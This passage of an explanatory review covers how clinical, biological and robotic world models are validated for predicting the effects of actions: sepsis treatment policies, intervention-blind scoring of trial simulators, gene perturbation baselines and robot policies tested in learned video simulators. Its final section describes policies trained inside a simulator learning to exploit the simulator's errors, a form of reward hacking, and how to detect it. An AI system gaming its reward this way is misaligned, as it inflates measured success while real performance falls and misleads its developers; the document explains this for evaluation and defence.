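They then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical care physicians, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Following the model's single recommendation every time would have been optimal in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally in 56.3%, because they often adjusted poor advice to a better neighbouring dose. Physicians without advice chose optimally in 47.1%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. As with the pneumonia tool, showing doctors the advice is a different intervention from having them follow it every time. However, the experiment measured agreement with experts and involved no real patients.

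### What randomised trials can settle

Trials have begun to test the general direction of these policies. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, summarises a trial that randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. The first strategy resembles the AI Clinician's average advice. A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted more deaths in the early-vasopressor group by days 28 and 90, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not support the AI Clinician's average advice, but the trial did not test doses chosen for each patient's state.

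For vasopressin, the closest test is VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025). Each hospital alternates monthly between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4, with the first threshold chosen at random. The two thresholds lie on either side of the OVISS rule's typical dose of 0.20, and the higher one is close to what the doctors in OVISS did. The trial can therefore show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether a learned rule beats a fixed threshold. Its planned 2,050 patients gave it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6% (an odds ratio of about 0.77). It would be more likely to miss a smaller effect, such as the odds ratio of 0.81 in OVISS.

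Researchers could also use VASSPR to test off-policy evaluation. Before seeing the trial's result, they could estimate mortality under each of the two thresholds from the OVISS records and register the forecast, then compare it with the trial's result, as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did with CAROLINA. Testing the learned rule would require another trial arm, in which hospitals started vasopressin when the rule recommended it.

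## Trial simulators: does the model know what the drug does?

The AI Clinician's transition table was a small world model of one illness. Researchers now build much larger ones, often called patient world models, from health records, scans or trial reports. One proposed use is to simulate clinical trials, so that a company could pick a better design or recruit fewer patients. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS will hold a workshop on the subject, *World Models for High-Stakes Health* (2026), on 13 December. The AI Clinician's developers checked that their table reproduced the care it was built from but did not check its predictions for new treatment, and few developers of the newer models have gone further.

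### From forecasting to planning

Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*, sort patient world models into four levels:

- **L1, temporal prediction:** the model forecasts what happens next under whatever care patients usually get.
- **L2, action-conditioned prediction:** it also takes a treatment, or a movement of an instrument, as an input.
- **L3, counterfactual rollouts:** someone runs it forward under several alternative actions and compares the results to make a decision.
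- **L4, planning:** the system searches for the best sequence of actions itself.

"Counterfactual" here usually means comparing treatments before anyone has chosen one, which in Pearl's terms is an interventional question.

Most of the systems that Qazi and colleagues reviewed were at L1 or L2. Models of health records were mostly at L1, because few of them represent a drug, its dose and its timing as an action that a user could change. Models for surgery and ultrasound did better, since probe movements are easy to record. A year later, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. They placed one of ten example systems at L1, seven at L2, two at L3 and none at L4. According to *Medical world models*, the systems closest to closed-loop planning mainly guide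 ultrasound probes, catheters and surgical instruments, where the effect of each movement is visible almost at once.

The two L3 examples, MeWM and CLARITY, simulate how a tumour develops under a given treatment. *Medical World Model* (2026), a separate review with a similar title, divides L3 into two steps, projecting the course of one treatment and comparing several, and places both systems at the lower step. It adds that neither system has the evidence needed even for that step. MeWM's developers tested whether radiologists could tell simulated scans from real ones, and whether the system's choices matched the treatments doctors had given. Neither team compared the simulated course of disease with what happened to new patients who received that treatment.

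Two reviews published within three months of each other disagree about the same systems, mostly because they set the boundaries between levels differently. A level assigned by reading papers describes what a system is built to do. Fan and colleagues state this clearly and warn that each higher level adds assumptions that can't be verified from predictive accuracy under ordinary care.

The best prospective evidence in *Medical World Model* comes from two randomised diabetes trials. Simulation-guided treatment increased the share of time that patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range by 7 percentage points in a four-week trial of 28 people, and by 5 points in a six-month trial of 72. The trials were small, and the problem was unusually favourable because the physiology is well understood, the only action is the dose and timing of insulin, and a sensor measures the result continuously.

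### Changes in the expected direction

Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) show in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* how a simulator can pass a weaker kind of test. They trained a model on the records of more than 300,000 patients at a Tokyo hospital to predict the next diagnosis, prescription or test result, much as a language model predicts the next word. For 195 Covid-19 admissions in 2023, they altered one entry in each record and simulated the following week 256 times.

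Raising the level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, increased both deaths and use of the antiviral drug remdesivir among the simulated patients. Raising creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, increased deaths but reduced remdesivir use. Nobody can observe what would have happened to these altered patients, so the team checked only whether each change went in the direction doctors would expect. Seven of the nine changes did, though not all seven were statistically significant.

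An ordinary forecasting model could pass this test by learning that patients with more inflammation die more often and that doctors give them more remdesivir. The rise in prescriptions reflects doctors' habits, not what remdesivir does for a patient. The simulated deaths also don't show that a drug which lowered C-reactive protein would save anyone. A test of the interventional question would simulate the same patients with and without remdesivir, then compare the difference in outcomes with the results of randomised trials of the drug.

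### The same model with the drug hidden

RCT-DUPLICATE compared hand-built studies with 32 trials, one at a time. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, made this kind of comparison for thousands of trials at once, aiming to score a single model on every trial a public registry could supply.

Koyun extracted 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 of the 30,119 completed phase 2 and phase 3 trials with results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. A contrast is the trial's main outcome in a treatment group minus the same outcome in a comparison group. If 40% of patients recover on a drug and 25% on placebo, the contrast is 0.15. About three-quarters of the comparison groups received a placebo, a sham treatment or nothing, and the rest received another active treatment. Koyun used the 7,789 contrasts posted before 2023 for training and the 2,207 posted later for testing. The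 main results cover 878 test contrasts with yes-or-no outcomes, from 655 trials.

A model can predict such contrasts fairly well without any information about the drug. The disease, the outcome measure, the type of patient and the type of comparison group all help to predict how large a difference the trial will report. Koyun therefore gave each model an intervention-blind copy. The copy gets the same trials and the same information about the disease, outcome, entry criteria and design, but not the name or description of the treatment in either group. Interventional skill is the share of the blind copy's squared error that disappears when the model can use the treatment information:

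*interventional skill = 1 − MSE(full) / MSE(blind)*

A score of zero means that knowing the drug made no difference. Computer-vision researchers use a similar baseline. If a program can answer questions about pictures without being given the pictures, its accuracy is poor evidence that it can interpret them.

Koyun tested a model that combines many small decision trees and was trained only on the registry, along with three language models that read each trial's protocol and estimated the contrast. The table first gives each model's ordinary skill, which is the fraction by which it reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average contrast in the training data.

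| Model | Skill, drug hidden | Skill, drug shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained model | 0.297 | 0.211 | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.293 | 0.351 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.356 | 0.404 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

Sonnet 5 leaves 0.430 of the error with the drug shown and 0.538 with it hidden, so its interventional skill is 1 − 0.430 / 0.538 = 0.20. The registry-trained model leaves 0.789 with the drug shown and 0.703 with it hidden, so its score is 1 − 0.789 / 0.703 = −0.12.

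All four models predict trial results when measured by ordinary skill, but about four-fifths of Sonnet 5's skill (0.462 of 0.570) remains when the drug is hidden. (Koyun's discussion puts this share at about two-thirds, which does not fit the figures.) Even without knowing the drug, Sonnet 5 beats the registry-trained model with full information, so ranking first on accuracy would be little evidence that it knows what drugs do. Its gain from knowing the drug is real but small. Squared error falls by 20%, which reduces the typical error by 11%, from roughly 16.4 percentage points to 14.6.

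Chance variation in the trials cannot explain such low scores. Koyun estimates that a perfect forecast of the true effects would have scored 0.82 against Sonnet 5's blind copy and 0.87 against the registry-trained one.

The registry-trained model's score is negative partly because the model compressed the words about the drug and the words about the outcome into the same 120 numbers, so drug information displaced some of the outcome information. Versions that kept the two apart scored between −0.05 and −0.01, which is no detectable skill. Using earlier trials of the same drug did not help either. For 246 test contrasts, Koyun adjusted the blind prediction by its error in those trials, and the score was still −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.05). Koyun suspects that the language models do better because their training text covers pharmacology and the effects of drug classes, which the registry does not describe.

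The scores also depend on clean data. In an audit of 100 contrasts from an early version of the benchmark, only 76 compared a proper treatment group with a proper comparison group. Some of the others compared two doses of the same drug. After Koyun repaired the pairings, 96 were valid in a new audit. The repair lowered Sonnet 5's interventional skill from 0.39 to 0.27 when its prompt included the group descriptions investigators had posted with their results. Those descriptions can reveal the outcome, for example by mentioning that patients responded, so the table uses prompts limited to the registered protocol.

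### Swapped groups and the wrong drug

Koyun then altered the prompts to test whether Sonnet 5 used the treatment information sensibly. Swapping the treatment and comparison groups should reverse the sign of the predicted difference. Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of the 742 contrasts where the original prediction was not close to zero. The registry-trained model's prediction changed sign in only 7%, because its predictions depend little on which group the words describe.

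This check is useful for catching gross errors, but it is easy to pass. A model that predicted the same benefit over placebo for every drug would get a perfect score.

A test that substitutes an unrelated drug is harder to pass by luck. Koyun replaced the treatment with loratadine, a hay fever drug, in trials of heart and metabolic disease, and with ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, in all the others. Koyun recorded the expected results before the first run. Predicted effects shrank by 3.5 percentage points on average and by 7.3 points in placebo-controlled trials, although the placebo-controlled result missed one of the criteria set in advance. The squared error was 87% higher than with the drug hidden. A model that uses drug names should behave this way, because a false name should make its predictions worse.

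Both checks used the richer prompt, which included the posted group descriptions, so they do not directly test the predictions behind the score of 0.20. They also cannot show that the predicted effects are the right size.

### What the blind copy can still work out

The description of a trial can reveal a lot about the drug even when the drug's name is hidden. For example, a trial that admits only ulcerative colitis patients who have never taken a biologic drug, and measures remission, is very probably testing one of a few known kinds of advanced therapy. Koyun asked Haiku 4.5 to guess the missing treatment from the blind prompts. The model named the right class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with 2% and 1% when Koyun scored the same guesses against the treatment from a randomly chosen trial.

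The blind copy therefore already uses some information about the drug, and interventional skill measures only what the specific name and description add. Koyun calls this score a conservative lower bound on what the treatment information contributes. That is in slight tension with Koyun's claim that positive interventional skill is necessary for getting treatment effects right. If the rest of the protocol fully revealed the drug, a flawless simulator would score zero. Positive skill is necessary only to the extent that the blind copy cannot infer the treatment, which is why Koyun recommends reporting how well the hidden treatment can be guessed alongside the score.

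### Results that the model may have read

Sonnet 5's score of 0.20 could partly reflect memory, because its training data may include the published results of the test trials. The data run to January 2026, and none of the 878 contrasts comes from a trial that finished and reported after that.

Llama 3.1 has a documented training cutoff of December 2023, so Koyun could test it on 217 contrasts from 152 trials that finished later and had no earlier publication. Its interventional skill was 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) on these contrasts and 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) on the others. The difference is well within the range of chance, though memorisation could also produce a lower score on the later trials. With the richer prompt, the score was 0.09 on both sets. These results cannot establish whether Llama's skill comes from memorisation, and they provide no evidence about Sonnet 5.

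Researchers could remedy this by registering a model's predictions, with and without the drug, for several hundred trials that have not yet reported, then comparing them with the results. This would apply the method that the RCT-DUPLICATE team used for CAROLINA on a larger scale.

### Confident and wrong

Someone using a simulator to plan a trial also needs to know how far off its estimates might be. Each language model gave a 90% interval with every estimate, and these intervals should contain the true result nine times in ten. Sonnet 5's intervals contained it 70% of the time, and the smaller models' intervals contained it 58% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the prompt named the drug.

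For the registry-trained model, Koyun used conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals from the model's errors on earlier trials. The intervals covered 91% of results from the same period as the training data and 87% of results from later trials. But they were 60 percentage points wide on average, and an interval that runs from a 20-point harm to a 40-point benefit is of no use for planning a trial.

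A partial solution is to answer only the easier questions. Sonnet 5's average error was 9.8 percentage points overall and 3.9 points for the quarter of predictions with the narrowest intervals, so interval width helps identify its more accurate predictions. But a user would want a guarantee, such as an average error of at most 8 points among the answered questions. Koyun chose a cut-off for the registry-trained model that met this target on earlier data. The same cut-off gave an average error of 9.5 points on other trials from the same period and 10.0 on later ones. An early version of the study chose the cut-off using the test trials themselves, so it was certain to meet any target.

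Koyun concludes that a model with real interventional skill but such poor intervals is more dangerous in decision-making than a model with no skill. That is debatable as a general rule, but the worry is understandable, because people who see that a model is often right about drugs will trust its intervals more than they should.

### From trial averages to patients

Interventional skill can be positive for the wrong reason, because a drug's name may be correlated with something else that affects the result, such as its manufacturer's habits. The trials are also a selected group, since investigators post results for only a minority of those due to report. Every contrast is an average over a trial's patients, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict which treatment suits a given person, let alone what a different treatment would have done for someone already treated.

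The models in Koyun's study read protocols and do not simulate individual patients. Developers could test any patient world model the same way by using it to predict the average result in each group of a trial. But no public benchmark links detailed patient records to posted trial results, so nobody has done this for most of the systems in the reviews.

### What counts as one treatment

Researchers have to decide what a treatment consists of before they can hide, swap or change it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Intervention Granularity Matters* using Clin-JEPA, a world model of intensive care that reads an hourly text description of each patient's condition and treatment.

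They first checked 945,707 patient-hours of records to see which parts of a treatment occur together. Some parts never appeared without another. For example, all twenty settings of the dialysis circuit appeared only in hours with dialysis. An edit that gives one of these settings to a patient who is not on dialysis therefore describes an hour that never occurred in the data. This violates positivity, so the model's answer will be a guess.

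The experiment used 1,019 occasions when doctors put a patient on a ventilator. For each one, the researchers found the patient whose previous 24 hours had been most similar and compared two edits to the treatment text. One copied a single ventilator setting from that patient, such as the oxygen concentration, and the other copied every recorded setting. The researchers measured the model's response as the distance between its next-hour predictions with the edited and original text, relative to the size of the original prediction.

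| Setting | Response to this setting alone | Response to the whole bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen concentration | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Pressure at the end of a breath | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Breathing rate | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| Volume per breath | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| Ventilator mode | 0.042 | 0.066 |

The bundle had the larger effect for all five settings. This is partly because some edits change the text more than others, but a gap remained after Wang and colleagues adjusted for that. Someone who tested the model by changing only one setting might therefore conclude that it hardly responds to ventilation.

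Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger response is not necessarily more accurate, and they had no real outcomes to compare it with. The distances also have no clinical unit. The single-setting edits are hard to interpret because every working ventilator has an oxygen concentration and a volume, whether or not a nurse wrote them down, and two-thirds of the ventilated hours in the records mention no settings at all. A text with one setting is therefore more like an incomplete note about a treatment than a description of a different treatment.

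They therefore advise developers to define an action as a combination that occurs in real care and that clinicians have reviewed, to take its values from similar patients, and to recalculate any summary that depends on it. If someone removes one blood-pressure drug but leaves the total dose unchanged, for example, the text contradicts itself. The model can then answer questions only about whole combinations. When two parts of a treatment never occur apart, no analysis of those records alone can separate their effects.

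### Switching genes on and off

Similar troubles occur in cell biology, where experiments are plentiful, so poor data on treatments does not seem to explain them all. Biologists can turn a chosen gene up or down in cultured cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Confounding is a minor problem because the experimenters choose the gene. Several deep-learning models aim to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done yet.

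Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven of these models with very simple rules. In one test, the models learned from experiments on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. The simple rule added the effects of the two genes:

*activity(A and B) = activity(A) + activity(B) − activity(unaltered cells)*

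All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula. The formula cannot predict interactions, in which a pair's effect is larger or smaller than the sum of its parts' effects, but the models were no better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change from unaltered cells.

In another test, the models predicted the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in the training experiments. One intervention-blind baseline always predicted the average result of all the training experiments. None of the deep-learning models tested consistently beat it. Their output showed the reason, which was that for most of the measured genes, three models made the same prediction whichever gene was altered. A linear model that had learned from similar experiments in another type of cell did better. Training on millions of undisturbed cells added little, which fits the general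 point that observations alone do not reveal the effects of actions.

The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and other researchers have disputed its measures. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common scores reward a model for predicting the average, so a model that predicts better may not score higher. This criticism is fair, because most genes barely respond to a given change and many changes produce the same broad shift, which makes the average hard to beat on a score that covers everything. *Systema*, a framework published in the same month as the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that all the models it tested could approximate a cell's overall activity after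 a change, but that their predictions of how that activity changed correlated only modestly with the truth. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still unresolved.

The latest comparison favours neither side. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, ran eight methods on six datasets. The best was a random forest, a fairly simple method, given a catalogue of known gene functions. They also found a flaw in a standard scoring method. Many models predict one average cell, which the scoring software copies until there are as many predicted cells as real ones. A significance test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, so even tiny predicted effects count as significant. On the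 measure most affected, changing the number of genes scored from 50 to 4,000 (or as many as were available) changed which method ranked first in 87% of comparisons.

*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) proposes a score that is similar to Koyun's test but doesn't need a second model. For each responding gene, it measures how well the model ranks the possible interventions by whether they affect that gene. A model that has learned only that some genes respond to almost any intervention gets no credit. The equivalent for a trial simulator would be to fix the disease, patients and outcome, and ask which of several drugs has the largest effect.

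## Robots tested inside learned simulators

Robot developers can check a simulator more directly than drug developers can, because they can put the same objects back on the table and try a different movement. But testing a policy (the program that turns a robot's camera images into movements) on a real robot is slow, because somebody has to watch many runs and reset the scene after each one. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Developers have therefore begun to run policies inside video world models and use the success rate there to estimate the real one.

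### How the simulated trial works

1. The world model starts from a real image of the scene.
2. The policy receives the image and an instruction, such as "put the banana into the basket", and outputs a short sequence of movements.
3. The world model generates video of what the robot's cameras would show during those movements.
4. The policy receives the generated images as if they came from real cameras, and outputs its next movements.
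5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the task ends. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

The policy and the simulator form a closed loop. After the first image, the policy reacts only to generated video, so small errors can build up. In the tests in *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), simple tasks took about 25 rounds and most of the harder ones took more than 80.

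Testing a robot in a learned simulator generates new records, whereas off-policy evaluation, as used for the AI Clinician, reweights old ones. The main weakness of this method is that most of the simulator's training videos show successful demonstrations, with few examples of what happens when a grasp misses.

To validate such a simulator, developers run several policies inside and outside it, then compare the success rates. Rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1 if the simulator puts the policies in the right order, which is enough for choosing the best one. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap in percentage points, which matters when deciding whether a policy is good enough to use. Bias is the average gap with its sign kept, and shows whether the simulator overestimates success rates on average. A simulator that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 points would have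 a perfect rank correlation and a bias of 20 points.

### WMBench: the right outcome and the good-looking video

Ma and colleagues, at the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, released a benchmark called WMBench in July 2026. It contains 2,989 recordings of real robots on eight families of tasks. People controlled the robot remotely in about half of them, and policies controlled it in the rest, sometimes failing. The team compared seven video world models and also ran a public challenge that more than 100 teams entered. From the entries they took 324,000 generated video segments and chained them into complete runs of 20 to 30 segments, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs. Three people scored each run against the real one:

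| | Good video | Flawed video |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the real run | 3 | 2 |
| Different outcome | 1 | 0 |

A video with poor image quality and the right outcome scores higher than a good-looking video with the wrong outcome. Averaging the scores can hide how often a model gets the outcome right. A model that scores 2 on every run gets every outcome right, while one that scores 3 on two-thirds of its runs and 0 on the rest has the same average but gets a third of the outcomes wrong. Anyone comparing policies would want the share of right outcomes reported separately.

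Ma and colleagues then calculated how closely automatic video metrics followed this score across the challenge entries.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | The scene looks plausible in three dimensions | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | The video shows the requested task | 0.84 |
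| Semantic alignment | Text descriptions of the generated and real videos match | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | An AI model's rating of contact and physics | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | Textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The last two are negative because a frozen video, in which the robot ignores every command, is extremely stable.

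These correlations don't establish the paper's main conclusion, that long rollouts faithful to the robot's actions matter more than short-term realism. Of all the groups of metrics, visual fidelity had the highest correlation with the score (0.78), partly because the score includes a point for a good video. Two other experiments support the conclusion better.

One evaluation compared generated video with real video over 40 seconds using PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel similarity (higher is better). Two models, SVD and Wan 2.1, scored similarly over the first eight seconds, at 14.1 and 14.5, so a test on short clips would have missed the difference that appeared later. Over the last eight seconds, SVD had fallen to 6.9, while Wan 2.1 was still at 13.4.

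The other experiment varied how the model receives the action, and measured how closely the simulated arm followed the recorded path on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with no action input scored 0.158. A model that received actions through cross-attention, a common method, scored 0.162, and one that received them as maps aligned with the video's pixels scored 0.353. The model with no action input is an intervention-blind baseline, like the blind copies in Koyun's study of drug trials. This baseline was needed to show that the cross-attention model made almost no use of the actions it received.

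Ma and colleagues' recommendation to add general videos of physical events to the training data depends on photometric consistency, a metric that their own analysis discredits. These videos raised an average of seven metrics from 0.565 to 0.614, but with photometric consistency excluded from the average, they lowered it slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

The paper's own model, GigaWorld-1, beat the strongest general-purpose video model by 14.9%, but that figure is an average of automatic metrics and does not measure agreement with real outcomes. The more relevant test ran policies in a closed loop on four tasks. The policies' success rates in GigaWorld-1 were closer to those on the real robot than their success rates in three challenge entries, which often overestimated success.

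### Missed grasps that turn into lifts

Learned simulators often overestimate a robot's success because they show an object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has closed on empty air. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has learned that objects rise after grippers close.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately provoked this error by altering recorded arm movements so that some would miss. They generated video for 160 of the altered movements. Human annotators found implausible interactions in 48% of the videos from the first version of the model. The team then trained a second model on human labels to recognise such defects, and used its scores to retrain the first. The defect rate fell to 6%.

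Standard scores had barely revealed the defects. The arm followed the altered movements about equally well in both versions (0.874 and 0.883 on a scale where 1 is best). On the unaltered movements, PSNR rose only from 22.7 to 23.1, and a composite quality score was slightly higher for the version with the defects. Like the pneumonia test set, the recorded movements included too few of the relevant cases.

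Li and colleagues also tested whether the improved model estimates success rates better. They took movements from 240 runs, ten for each combination of four policies, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, and compared the generated outcomes with those in a physics simulator, a program that calculates motion from physical laws. The mean absolute error in success rate was 7.1 percentage points, against 12.9 for a baseline model. The bias was only 0.4 points because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. Counted in runs, the model produced one success too many overall and got at least 17 outcomes wrong. The test was easier than a closed-loop test because the movements were fixed in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated images.

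Wang, Yan and colleagues tried another remedy, which was to supply the missing failures. They replayed successful movements in a physics simulator with the hand slightly out of place, kept the runs in which the object stayed down, and added them to the training data. They then tested three policies on four tasks with real robots. The straight line that best fits their results shows what changed:

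| Real success rate | Simulated, without failure data | Simulated, with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

With failure data, the model overestimated bad policies much less and rated good ones slightly lower. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so correlation alone would have suggested that the failure data made little difference.

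Simulators can also err in the other direction. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in a physics simulator, in their own world model and in a reference world model. Across all eight, the reference model had a respectable correlation of 0.91 with the physics simulator. But it underrated the three best policies:

| Success in the physics simulator | Success in the reference model |
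|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The simulator ranked the best policy last of the three. It therefore failed at what developers mostly need a simulator for, which is choosing among their strongest candidates. By contrast, PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the correct order, with a mean absolute error of 2.8 points.

### How much a correlation of 0.95 proves

| World model | Compared with | Policies and tasks | Result |
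|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-1 | Real robots | Closed loop on 4 tasks | Closer to real success rates than three challenge entries |
| ProWorld | Real robots | 3 policies, 4 tasks | Rank correlation 0.94 |
| PrimeSim | Physics simulator | 8 policies, 10 tasks | Rank correlation 1.00 |
| DreamTrue | Physics simulator | 4 policies, 3 tasks at 2 difficulties, movements replayed | Rank correlation 0.94 |

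The two comparisons that look best on paper used a physics simulator rather than real robots. A physics simulator can restore a scene exactly and run hundreds of trials, which gives clean statistics, but it has its own errors, particularly with soft objects and contact. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that all their closed-loop evidence comes from simulation, and that how well PrimeSim can stand in for physical robots remains an open question.

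The real-robot evidence is limited. ProWorld tests 12 pairs of policy and task with 200 real runs, or about 17 per pair, so the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds half the time could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The pairs are not independent, because the same three policies recur on every task, but even if they were, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.83 to 0.99.

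Pooling different tasks creates a further problem, which an invented example makes plain. Here the simulator cannot tell the policies apart at all, and simply gives each task's average:

| Invented data | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Simulator, for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Task 2 | 25% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Task 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Task 4 | 75% | 85% | 95% | 85% |

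Policy C beats policy A by 20 points on every task, but the simulator cannot detect this because it ignores which policy is being tested. Its predictions still have a 0.96 correlation with the real success rates, because some tasks are harder than others. ProWorld's correlation of 0.95 and DreamTrue's 0.94 also pool results across tasks. Both figures are still informative, since two rival world models scored only 0.33 and 0.67 on ProWorld's 12 pairs, so even ranking tasks by difficulty is evidently not trivial. But to show that a simulator can choose between policies, developers should report the correlation within each task, or compare the pooled correlation with that of a baseline that ignores the policy, as this simulator does. The PrimeSim test avoids the problem because it compares each policy's overall success on the same ten tasks.

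All four teams also evaluated their own models, and often used another model to judge success. Ma and colleagues trained a judge that matched human scores exactly on 88% of videos and came within one level on 99%, which they call near-perfect agreement. However, a one-level error can change a wrong outcome into a right one, because the dividing line falls between 1 and 2 on their scale. A partial safeguard is to use real success rates measured by someone else. Wang, Yan and colleagues did this in a second test, using the official results of two policies on six tasks from RoboChallenge, a public testing platform, but those results were already known. In a stricter test, researchers would register the simulated success rates of other laboratories' policies before anyone ran those policies on real robots.

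### Same start, different action

An error in the model affects the success rate only if it changes the outcome of a whole task. A more direct test is to run the model twice from the same state with different actions and compare the predictions. Researchers often call the second action "counterfactual", though predicting its effect is an interventional question.

Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, ran this test on small models of soft objects in a two-dimensional physics simulator, where any state can be copied exactly. In 41.5% of the pairs, the two actions moved the object so little that the resulting images were identical, so a model that sees only images should not be penalized for predicting the same outcome for both.

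Subramanian therefore concentrated on the 579 pairs with the clearest visible differences. In two training runs, the model's predictions typically differed by only about 7% and 15% as much as they should have. (The paper reports squared differences, which give 0.5% and 2%.) Changing the model's starting state by a matching amount moved its predictions far more, so the weak response was specific to the action. Prediction error did not reveal this problem. Across four training runs, swapping in the wrong action changed the error by less than 0.04%, and models with no action input had lower error in two of the four.

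A large response is not necessarily a correct one. Let *Δ_true* be the real difference between the results of the two actions, and *Δ_model* the difference that the model predicts. Two quantities are then worth measuring:

*response ratio = |Δ_model| / |Δ_true|*

*contrast error = |Δ_model − Δ_true| / |Δ_true|*

Suppose one action pushes a cup 10 cm to the left and the other leaves it alone. A model that ignores actions predicts no difference, so its response ratio is 0 and its contrast error is 1. A model that predicts the cup will move 10 cm to the right has a perfect response ratio of 1, but its contrast error is 2, which is worse than ignoring the action. Subramanian measured only the size of the response, as Clin-JEPA did with its ventilator edits, and says that the direction remains untested.

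*WorldSimProbe* (Davies et al., 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, goes further by checking what both the robot and the objects do. Three of its five tests check whether the arm responds properly to small changes in a command, follows very different paths, and preserves the style of movements from different sources. The fourth checks that an object stays still when the arm moves without touching it. The fifth checks whether objects respond correctly to pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping. All six models compared got their lowest score on the fifth test. PrimeSim led with 37.1 and the others scored between 22 and 25, although they scored between 41 and 77 on the three arm tests. Scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the DreamTrue result, in which the arm moved correctly but the objects did not.

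### Policies that learn from the simulator's mistakes

The policies discussed so far were fixed before the simulator scored them. Developers also want to train policies inside the simulator by rewarding whatever succeeds there. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them, because a policy can learn during training to exploit the simulator's errors.

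In an invented example, a policy can pick up a block with a firm grasp or a hasty one. The firm grasp works 70% of the time in reality, but the simulator shows 10% of its failures as successes, so its simulated success rate is 73%. The hasty grasp works only 20% of the time in reality, but the fingers hide the block from the camera and the simulator handles hidden objects badly. It shows 80% of the hasty grasp's failures as successes, which gives a simulated success rate of 84%. Training inside the simulator will therefore move the policy from the firm grasp to the hasty one, raising simulated success from 73% to 84% while real success falls from 70% to 20%.

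If every policy in the validation study had used the firm grasp, the simulator would have been accurate to within three points, and the study would not have revealed the problem. Simulators could realistically fail in this way when objects are hidden. Li and colleagues caution that when the view is blocked, their image-based defect detector may reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong. Even selecting the best of many policies carries a milder form of the same risk, because the simulator is likely to overrate the winner.

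Only one experiment in these studies trained a policy inside the model, and it found no sign that the policy exploited the model's errors. Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps, rewarding it whenever an image classifier judged that any frame showed a completed task. The policy's success rate in the physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. This is encouraging, but it was one deliberately short run, checked against a physics simulator, and longer training gives a policy more opportunity to find errors. The reward is also an obvious target for exploitation, because a single misclassified frame is enough to earn it.

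Developers can detect exploitation during training by regularly running the current policy on a real robot from the same starting scenes and comparing its real and simulated success rates. If the simulated rate keeps rising while the real rate stalls or falls, the policy is learning to exploit the simulator's mistakes, even if the simulator ranked earlier policies accurately.

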